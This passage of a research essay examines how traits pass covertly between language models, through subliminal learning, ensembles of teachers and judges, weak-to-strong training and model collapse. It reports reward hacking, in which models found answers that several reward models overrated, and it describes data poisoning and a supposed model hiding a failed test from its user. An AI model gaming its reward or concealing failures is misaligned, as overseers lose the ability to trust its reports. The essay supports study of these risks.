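Later experiments with language models contradict the claim that a shared start is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, in which they could vary the starting weights and the training data separately. Some Pythia models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers had to retrain two of them.

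Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained thousands of students on those sequences. Control students were trained on numbers written by a model without the preference. The table counts only students that gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did. Its last column gives the median rise in that probability among those students, relative to matched controls.

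| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
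| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every condition. For Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect across all students was smaller than the medians. Separate lineages therefore greatly weakened hidden transfer but did not stop it. A few students were far above the median, including one that gained 61 percentage points from a Pythia teacher with different starting weights and data order.

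Shared starting weights were not enough for strong transfer, either. Changing only the order of Pythia's training data reduced the median rise from 35.3 points to 6.0. Most of the protection in this case came from separate training. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so these figures may not match what happens in practice. By contrast, training barely harmed the OLMo models.

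Tang and colleagues then tried on-policy distillation. They gave the teacher a preference for bears by training it on documents that presented the bear as people's favourite animal. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned bears. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The pairs included Pythia models of different sizes and Qwen models from two generations. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

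This weakens the case for the remedy, because developers of large models already use on-policy distillation to combine several teachers. Transfer also depended on direction. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A developer who finds that one model passes hidden traits only weakly to another therefore cannot assume that transfer is also weak in the other direction.

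### Why the experiments disagree

Blank and colleagues also tried and failed to pass preferences between different models. They tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in both directions between Qwen and OLMo. In four of the six tests, the student named the animal less often after training than before, and the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points. Even within the Qwen family, when the student was a different size from the teacher, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points, compared with a rise of 65.7 points when the teacher and student were the same model.

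The results may differ partly because the experiments could detect different things. Blank and colleagues counted the animals that chat models named, whereas Tang and colleagues measured the probability of an animal's name in models without chat training. An increase of one or two points in that probability might not change many answers. Tang and colleagues also tried many training settings and looked for transfer in any of them, so they were more likely to find settings where it occurs. In both sets of results, number sequences transmit traits much less between models than within one.

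Whether a difference in lineage blocks a hidden trait also depends on how the trait is transmitted. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a student that had the teacher's starting weights with one built on a different base. When the signal depended on the network's inner layers, the first student acquired more of the trait in all sixteen trials, and the second acquired almost none. When the signal ran through the models' output vocabulary, both students acquired the trait.

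Any model might be able to read some of the signals that Tang and colleagues found. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared as often as the teacher's first numbers did, but in no meaningful order. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. A teacher's preference for an animal can therefore show up partly in how often it uses certain numbers. A student from another lineage can copy those frequencies as easily as one from the same lineage can, but it might not then acquire the preference for the animal.

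The signal in on-policy distillation was less hidden. The word "bear" was missing from the text, but the teacher still assigned it a probability at every position, and the student could learn directly from those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply even within one model, and there was almost none from the smaller of two Pythia models to the larger. The averaging rules for ordinary answers should also apply to this signal. If one teacher out of three gives "bear" too high a probability, a mean would dilute the excess and a median would ignore it.

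Hidden traits can also pass between models through ordinary prose, which can express a preference in more ways than a list of numbers can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Successors learn from broad collections of text, so experiments in which traits failed to transfer through numbers may make separate lineages look safer than they are.

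### Traits in a judge's scores

A student can acquire a teacher's traits without access to any of the teacher's text or probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen students write eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt. A judge that was made from the student's own base model and preferred a particular animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Training then made the student more likely to write lists like those with higher scores.

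Students change for many reasons during such training, so Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that had the same starting point but whose judges preferred different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. All 17 shifts were toward the animal the judge preferred. For a mid-sized effect, the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between the runs, which rarely changed the animal the student named.

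Some of the traits were harmful. A Qwen student became more likely to describe itself as harsh after training on scores from a judge biased toward harsh answers, even though the judge had scored only meaningless strings. These shifts were also small, at most about one percentage point in the student's implied choices.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, or in any of 16 tests with larger judges of either family. The preference did affect these judges' scores, but it made them favour different strings from the ones the student's own model would have favoured. Most of their influence on the student therefore did not change its preference. The exception was when the student wrote invented words, because all the judges, from both families, favoured strings containing letters from their animal's name. Several judges with the same preference could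 reinforce one another through a shared cue like that, although Kim and Choi used only one judge in each run.

### Different traits and shared traits

The effect of averaging depends on whether the teachers share a trait and whether they express it in the same way. Suppose the student in the two-weight model has three teachers that started from the same weights as it did. If only one likes owls, their average number output is 1/3, and the student's liking for owls ends at 0.17, compared with 0.5 with that teacher alone. If all three like owls, the average is 1 and the student still ends at 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the theorem. A student of several same-origin teachers moves according to the average change in their weights, so a trait that only one teacher has shrinks as more teachers are added, but a trait they all share does not.

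Using teachers from separate lineages can weaken the transfer of a shared trait if each teacher encodes it differently. Every teacher in the digit experiment could read digits, but averaging still removed most of the transfer for this reason. Separate lineages don't help with a trait that any student can pick up. If several teachers assign too high a probability to the same word, for example, their signals add up whatever their ancestry.

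Teachers with different traits may still share something that averaging would not cancel. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for colours and found that students often acquired a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. One teacher loved crimson and another loved vermilion, and the students of each gained more liking for red than for their teacher's colour. A student of both teachers might therefore learn to like red, with averaging removing only the preference for a particular shade.

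Zhao and Zhong also gave a single teacher two favourite colours at once. In 58% of pairs where the two preferences shifted the model's activations in opposing directions, one colour became more likely than in a control student and the other less likely. The same happened in 22% of pairs where the preferences shifted activations in similar directions. At least with a single teacher, conflicting traits do not always weaken equally.

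The evidence on language models is mostly about traits that only some of the sources carry. Egan and colleagues describe a method by Narang and colleagues for tasks with several training datasets, a minority of which carry a hidden trait. The method uses agreement to keep the trait out of the system's final text, but a model trained on one of the affected datasets still learns the trait. None of the experiments described here gave the same hidden trait to several language-model teachers from different lineages. Developers should worry most about this case, because models from rival companies already share many visible mistakes.

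Someone could also create a shared trait on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to give the model a chosen behaviour. Using several teachers helps if the attacker can reach the training data of only a few. If the same material gets into the training data of most teachers, averaging will not remove its effects.

The closest evidence on shared traits comes from an experiment by Egan and colleagues with one teacher and several tasks. They trained a separate copy of the same base model on the teacher's data for each task, then compared how the copies' weights changed. The changes needed for particular tasks varied, so they partly cancelled when averaged, but the change linked to the hidden trait was much the same in every copy, so it remained. This is only an analogy for several teachers that share a trait, since the experiment did not test that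 case.

Egan and colleagues used this consistency to find the trait. Their method averages the weight changes and gives less importance to directions in which the copies disagree. It recovered the hidden animal preferences without prior information about them, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss in the student's performance. But the method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to exaggerate the change in a test model and see what it does.

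## Using earlier generations as an ensemble of teachers

A developer that has already trained several models can use all of them, not just the latest, as teachers for the next successor. It could also use checkpoints from different stages of one model's training, or several reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Older models may lack a fault that the latest one has just acquired, so they could outvote it. But they are usually less competent, and they may share the latest model's faults because they were trained on much the same data with similar methods.

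Pooling output differs from averaging weights, which some developers do to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. *GLiDE* (2026) describes five short rounds of training for a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. After each round, the training program averaged the new weights with the ones the round had started from. This halves every change from that round, including any that introduces a fault, but it does not reduce earlier faults, because both sets of weights contain them.

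### Why an ensemble can beat its members

In 1996 Breiman and Shang trained a single decision tree to imitate a collection of trees, as Yamamoto and Wainwright recount in *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026). In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed training the student on the teacher's probabilities, which has generally worked better than training it on the teacher's labels. A student trained this way can keep much of an ensemble's accuracy while needing only the computation of one model to run.

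It is less obvious why the ensemble should be more accurate in the first place, since its members may share the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) attributes the gain to the structure of the data. Suppose most photographs of herons show both a long bill and long legs. A network that detects the bill classifies nearly all of them correctly, so further training teaches it little about the legs. Another network, with different starting weights, may learn to detect the legs instead. Together they can recognise both a heron whose legs are under water and one whose bill is tucked away.

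A new network trained on the label "heron" would learn only one of these features, for the same reason. The ensemble's probabilities depend on both features, so a student has to learn both to match them. For data with this structure, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the ensemble is more accurate than a single network and that distillation can pass the gain to one student. Their theory also explains why a student can outperform a single teacher of the same design. The student may learn one feature because of its own starting weights and another from the teacher.

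Language models show the same effect. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 200 million tokens and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They estimated that a single model, however large, would not get below a loss of 3.43 on these data. Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models that differed only in random seed gave a lower loss than that. Distilling eight such models into a single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. Large ensembles did best with settings that overfitted each member to the data, which were not the best settings for a model on its own.

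Running an ensemble of large models takes a lot of compute because every member must process every token. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that a developer can distil a majority vote among reasoning models into a single model, using only prompts without correct answers.

These ensembles gain accuracy by combining evidence that individual members missed in the same data, so they cannot correct a false claim that nothing in the data contradicts.

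### Ensembles of reward models

During reinforcement learning, a model can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models should prevent this if only one of them scores a bad answer highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested how different the reward models have to be for this to work.

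They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on people's preferences between answers, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Some ensembles of five combined models from different pretrained copies, while others combined models fine-tuned from the same copy.

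In one test, a language model wrote many candidate answers to each prompt, and a reward model or ensemble picked the best. The table shows how often that answer beat one from the original model when the largest reward models were used. A still larger reward model judged each comparison.

| Who picked the answer | Summaries of Reddit posts (64 candidates) | Assistant replies (32 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
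| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged when choosing among many candidates. Given 16 summaries, two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same one 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with separate pretraining. A developer whose recent models all started from one base model should therefore expect them to vary less than models pretrained separately.

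Pretraining the reward models separately did not remove the flaws they all shared. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were in list form, among preferred and rejected replies alike. After reinforcement learning with the separately pretrained ensemble, about 50% were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since summaries with less information tend to contain fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training produced answers very different from those in the preference data, and that all the reward models misjudged these answers in the same direction. The judge in the table was trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed some of this. Using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge revealed more reward hacking.

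Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that do this by sharing most of their weights and differing only in small added parts, but this gives the members even more in common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) instead averaged scores from Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, which come from four different developers. The reward became smoother, but reward hacking continued because the model in training learned tricks that worked on all four.

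Checking whether the judges disagree does not detect this, just as the teachers in the drug example could all agree on a dose that was too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

Searching through more candidates makes shared errors more harmful, because the search is more likely to select an answer that the judges overrate. Leaving aside any error that applies equally to every answer, the expected overrating of the winner among K candidates is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average score's error. Suppose each judge's error has a part shared by all the judges and a part of its own, each with a variance of 1, so that v is 1 + 1/J for J judges. With 64 candidates, the upper bound is 4.1 for one judge, 3.2 for five and 2.9 for an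 unlimited number. With 1,024 candidates, it is 3.7 even for an unlimited number of judges.

In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also had judges choose among 32 answers that a very small, usually wrong model had written for each of 120 mathematics problems. A single judge picked a correct answer about 7% of the time on average, and five judges together did so 10% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so 37% of the time.

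### What a weaker teacher can add

In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels. Goel and colleagues used it to test whether a student gains more from a teacher that makes different mistakes. They paired four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three of 7 to 9 billion and tried each pair on 15 language tasks with two possible answers. The small model first trained on correct answers to half of the training questions. It then labelled the other half, and the large model trained on those labels.

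| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before this training | 75.1% |
| Small teacher | 79.2% |
| Large model after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct answers instead | 86.3% |

The student gained most on tasks where its mistakes overlapped least with the teacher's, as measured by CAPA. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of this arose because the teacher also had a bigger lead in accuracy on those tasks. Controlling for that lead weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

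They also compared the trained student with a version of the large model trained on correct answers. Where the teacher was wrong but that version was right, the student was right 72% of the time, so it did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. Where only the teacher was right, the student was right 42% of the time, and it had probably learned many of these answers from the teacher. Where both were wrong, the student was right only about 12% of the time, little more than random variation between training runs would produce.

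An older predecessor could therefore be useful if it knows things that the successor does not. But the teachers in this experiment, though smaller than the student, were more accurate because they had been trained on correct answers. Goel and colleagues also tried three other small models, but dropped them because on some tasks they were less accurate than the student and made it worse. An old general-purpose model may likewise be less accurate than its successor on most questions and make it worse.

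In *EnsemW2S* (2025), a strong student learned more from a group of weak experts than from a single expert, but ended up about as accurate as the group itself. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a theoretical model in which the student learns a specialised skill from the teacher but forgets harder skills of its own if it trains too much on the teacher's output. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), another theoretical paper, also warns against overtraining, and adds that the weak model must perform well on new questions and have confidence that matches its accuracy.

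Weak models can also help during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers in turn. In the loss, they gave matching the teacher a weight of α and predicting the real next token a weight of 1 − α.

A teacher less than half the student's size, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's benchmark scores by an average of 1.3% with α at 0.2. At that setting, real text counts four times as much as the teacher, so it can correct many of the teacher's mistakes. But the two weakest teachers, trained on only 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on every measure. Stronger teachers were not always better. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised scores by 4.3%, while one nearly five times larger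 raised them by 2.8%. Lu and Liu tried six values of α and reported the best for each type of measure, so the smallest gains may be partly due to chance.

### When an older model improves the vote

Suppose that two recent models each get 10% of two-option questions wrong and are both wrong on 4%, which makes their error correlation 0.33. They then disagree on 12% of questions. A third voter can change the result only on those, so the error rate of the vote is:

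4% + 12% × (the third voter's error rate on the disputed questions)

| Third voter | Its error rate overall | Error correlation with each recent model | Its error rate on disputed questions | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another recent model | 10% | 0.33 | 40% | 8.8% |
| An older model | 20% | 0.10 | 30% | 7.6% |
| A much older model | 35% | 0.20 | 60% | 11.2% |

(The correlations assume that these third voters are wrong on 40%, 35% and 70% of the questions that both recent models get wrong.)

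The older model makes twice as many mistakes as another recent model, but it is a better third voter because fewer of its mistakes fall on the disputed questions. The much older model's errors are also less correlated with the recent models' errors than the recent models' errors are with each other. But it is wrong on most of the disputed questions, so a vote that includes it is less accurate than one recent model alone. The vote improves on a single recent model only if the third voter is right on more than half of the disputed questions, and no third voter can bring the error rate below 4%.

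Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the most accurate models would always make the best group. Correlated errors are therefore the only reason to prefer a weaker model. In one of their examples, a group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% chose the wrong answer to a medical question, while a mixed group averaging 72% chose the right one.

Another difficulty with a vote among generations is that the newest model is supposed to differ from the others. Suppose it votes with two predecessors. It has learned to answer 5% of questions that both of them get wrong, but a new fault makes it wrong on 1% that both get right. The predecessors outvote it in both cases, which removes the new knowledge along with the fault and leaves the group four percentage points less accurate than the newest model alone. A majority of predecessors improves accuracy only where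 the newest model has lost more than it has gained.

A developer could therefore use older models selectively, in areas where it suspects a decline, but it has to notice the problem first. For example, a model from before GPT-5.1 would probably have been a better teacher than GPT-5.4 on the use of the word "goblin".

Older models don't protect against faults inherited from a common ancestor, such as the one that Google's later Gemini 3 Pro models share. Pretraining each generation separately would add variety, but in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues the preference for lists persisted even with separate pretraining.

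Correct answers from outside the group can help with inherited faults. Yamamoto and Wainwright propose an alternative to imitation in which the student makes predictions for cases with known answers, and the teacher learns to predict the student's errors. The student uses the predicted errors to correct itself, and the process repeats. For one class of simple statistical models, they proved that this reduces error at the best possible rate as data accumulate, even though the teacher remains biased. They also tested it on small image-classification problems, but not on language models. A developer using a predecessor this way would have to keep retraining it, and would need reliable answers to the kinds of questions on which the models share a fault.

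## Mixing human and AI-generated data

Correct answers from outside a group of models can expose faults that all the models share, and those answers come mainly from people. Developers already train on a mixture of human and AI text, but researchers have mostly studied such mixtures as a way to prevent model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models repeatedly trained on model-generated data.

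### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that 1% of the stories people write about pets feature a tortoise. A developer trains a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, has it write 100 stories, and trains the next model only on those. The chance that none of the 100 features a tortoise is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives tortoises a probability of zero, and no later model trained this way will write about them. If two or three stories feature one, tortoises become more common but can still disappear later. The chance that they have disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five.

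No single round is biased against tortoises, since their average frequency over many repetitions stays at 1%. But a pet that disappears from the stories can't return, while any gain can be reversed in a later round. With M stories per round, the chance that two random stories feature different pets is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each round, until every story features the same pet. Larger samples slow this down, but rarer pets can still vanish quickly. With a million stories per round, a pet that features in one story in a million has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

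Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this argument to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early model collapse, in which rare cases are lost, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of articles, had it continue each passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. Later generations predicted the real articles less well. They produced more of the text that the first model rated as likely, but also some that it would almost never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

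### Replacing human data or adding to it

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the original articles. Developers normally keep their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two practices in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set as large as the first. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation predicted the original stories less well. When the new stories were added to the old ones, later generations did as well as the first or better. The improvement was not just due to having more data, because models trained on entirely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data were also AI-generated,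 but came from outside the loop.

A model that learns a single average shows why accumulation helps. If it learns from n measurements with variance v, its error has a variance of v/n. It then generates n new measurements around its own estimate. A successor that learns only from these inherits the old error and adds a new one of the same size, so after k generations the variance is k × v/n. If the developer pools all the batches instead, the newest makes up only 1/k of the data, and its random error adds only 1/k² as much variance:

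v/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

When data accumulates, the variance of the estimate never exceeds 1.65 × v/n. After ten generations it is 1.55 × v/n, compared with 10 × v/n when each generation's data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar upper limit for linear models. But accumulation never reduces the variance below v/n, because the pool gains no new information about the true average.

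Some of the later dispute was about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, concluded that the most dramatic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete their old data. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

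In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a stricter definition: a model has collapsed if more data no longer improve it. They proved that in some regression problems, where a model learns to predict a number, this can happen when only 1% of the training data are synthetic. A model can meet this definition even if its error never grows.

### How much human data is enough

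Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the case where a developer keeps all old data, adds a batch of mixed human and AI-generated data each round, and cannot tell which items are human. For data that follow a bell curve, they proved that the error shrinks towards zero as long as a fixed share of each batch, however small, is human. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough.

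The synthetic share of each batch determines how fast the error shrinks. If the share is less than half, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with human data alone. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10^15 times, so a developer at that level would see almost no improvement. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixed data. More synthetic data slowed its progress, as predicted, but when the synthetic share was large the model eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

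The proof depends on the synthetic data coming from the latest model, which improves as human data arrive. A fixed group of teachers doesn't improve, so a fault they share stays just as common no matter how many examples they generate.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Preventing Model Collapse* that stability requires more human data than earlier work had implied. Their theorem gives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability, and this ratio depends on how rare the rarest kind of output is. If that kind makes up 1% of human data, the formula gives more than 20,000 human examples for each synthetic one, even with perfect training and ordinary sampling. No developer could meet that ratio, but the theorem does not prove that lower ratios fail. It supports the claim that rare cases are the hardest to protect more strongly than it supports the need for any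 particular ratio.

A developer who can tell human from synthetic data can weight them differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* considers a case where each generation learns from equal amounts of new human data and the previous model's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) gives the best weight on the human data as the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62. The result is easy to check for a model that learns an average. Let w be the weight on human data, and let V be the long-run variance of the model's error, measured so that one human batch alone would give 1. Then:

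V = w² + (1 − w)² × (V + 1)

Solving for V at different weights gives a minimum of about 0.62, at w = 0.62. The synthetic data therefore reduce the variance by 38%, but only because they carry information from earlier human batches that the developer has thrown away. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) found that human data should get at least half the weight in every regression setting it covered.

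Experiments with language models also favour mixtures. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, when a third of the text was web pages rephrased by another model, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than on ordinary web text. Model-written textbooks were less useful, and a mixture containing two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that mixtures consistently beat synthetic text alone. Each of these comparisons covers one generation of training and measures general performance, which could improve while a particular fault remained.

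### Correcting a fault that all the teachers share

Suppose every teacher wrongly describes a certain drug as safe in pregnancy. A fraction h of the training examples on this question come from people and are correct, and the rest repeat the teachers' error. As with text from several teachers, the student learns the mixture, so it assigns probability h to the correct answer.

| Human share of examples | Correct if the student samples its answer | Correct if it always gives its likeliest answer | Correct if it samples and human examples count four times |
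|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 86% |

A student that always chooses its most likely answer gives the majority answer in the mixture. This is worse than sampling whenever people wrote less than half of the examples.

The share of human data on this question is the one that matters, because a developer whose training data are 80% human overall could still have almost no human examples about the drug. Human examples may be scarcest where developers rely most on synthetic data, since OpenAI used some of it to fill in subjects where training material was scarce. Rephrased web pages may help, because a person made the original claim and a careful rewrite preserves it, whereas a textbook that a faulty teacher writes from scratch would repeat the fault.

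Real students do more than match frequencies. One might learn to associate a human writing style with the claim that the drug is dangerous, and an AI assistant's style with the claim that it is safe. If it then worked as an assistant, it could give the wrong answer more often than the table suggests.

### Human text as a common cause

Human examples can correct the teachers' faults only if those faults did not come from human text. Rewards during training spread the goblin tic, and ordinary human writing, where goblins are rare, would counteract it. But if the teachers learned a wrong dose from an influential textbook, training the student on the same textbook reinforces the error. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) found that groups of models withstood repeated training on their own output better than a single model did. They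 also note that the few dominant models learn from similar data. Correcting errors that the teachers all learned from such data requires human evidence they have not seen, such as new measurements or an expert's check of the dose.

Adding more human annotators also only partly solves the problem, because people who read the same books can make the same mistakes. People seemed far more independent than models in Kohli's data, but ten human labels were still equivalent to only about six independent ones.

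### AI text in human data

Web text is also increasingly written or edited by AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

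*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share flagged by one detector, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two and corrected for the detectors' errors, which may explain part of the difference between their estimates. Old pages also lower the overall figure. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, over a third showed signs of AI. The Pew Research Center notes in its account of the methods that Dolezal and colleagues got a similar figure, 35% of newly published websites, from a different archive.

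Neither figure measures the AI share of a model's training text, because developers filter what they collect and a page can be only partly AI-written. Developers can also choose sources with less AI writing. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov domains, compared with about 10% on .com. Visokay and colleagues estimated 11.6% for the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% for the least central. Text from before late 2022 contains very little AI writing, but developers cannot use it to correct mistakes about later events.

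Paying people to write new text does not guarantee human data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had. These figures are shares of researchers, not of answers, and some researchers may have guessed wrong. The paper also cites two studies that measured language model use more directly. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that 34% of participants in their study on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

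In the drug example, contamination matters most when the developer gives human examples extra weight. Suppose 40% of the examples are labelled as human, but a quarter of those came from a model with the fault. If the developer counts each example labelled as human four times, the student is correct 55% of the time, compared with 73% if all the labels were right, because the mislabelled examples also get the extra weight.

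### Combining human and AI judgements

People can also judge answers instead of writing them, but this is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to use a few human labels and many AI ones.

With so few human labels, the developer gains more by using them to measure the AI judge's bias than by adding them to the pool. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer of two answers in 70% of 100,000 comparisons, while people would prefer it in 55%. Adding 1,000 human labels to the pool lowers the share favouring the longer answer only to 69.9%. But if people label 1,000 of the comparisons the AI has already judged, the developer can estimate that the judge picks the longer answer about 15 points more often than people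 do, and correct the whole set. The accuracy of this correction depends on the number of human labels, not on their share of the total.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), which also combines a small set of human data with a larger set of AI-generated data, defines bias as any departure from human preferences. By that definition, an AI judge that didn't share people's weakness for confident-sounding answers would count as biased, and correcting it would reintroduce that weakness.

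Adding a small number of well-chosen human labels to AI-generated ones can considerably improve agreement with people's preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that selects which comparisons to send to people and leaves the rest to GPT-4o. On a set of assistant conversations, GPT-4o alone matched people's preferences 74.7% of the time. A reward model trained with human labels on 6% of the data matched them 89.6% of the time. On summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%.

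This experiment varied the mix of human and AI feedback, but it measured agreement with human labels, not how a model trained on that feedback would behave. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. It divides a limited amount of human feedback among comparisons, lets an AI label the others, and evaluates the result by how well it serves simulated people with different preferences. It also trains a model on the combined labels, but tests whether that model predicts preferences better. A model could do well on both evaluations and still hide a failed test from its user, so an experiment on values would have to train models on different mixes and then give them a chance to hide one.

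## Passing traits through many generations of models

A student that copies a good trait imperfectly may lose little in one round of training, but the losses add up if each new model learns from the last. Suppose the trait is admitting when a test has failed, and a student acquires it from a teacher that has it with probability f, the copying fidelity. If f is 0.8 and each model has a single teacher, the trait survives ten generations with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Raising f to 0.95 increases that to about 60%, but the trait still disappears eventually unless f is exactly 1.

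Biologists have studied the same problem in animals that learn from one another. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) asked in *One cultural parent makes no culture* whether a skill such as cracking nuts could last if each young animal learned it from only one adult. Young animals cannot learn the skill from an adult that lacks it, and some fail to learn it from an adult that has it, so the share with the skill can only fall. Repeated lessons from the same adult slow the decline but do not stop it. Birdsong, which young birds learn from several tutors, is one of the most faithfully copied animal traditions, yet it has an error rate of 15% to 25% per generation.

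### When one good teacher is enough

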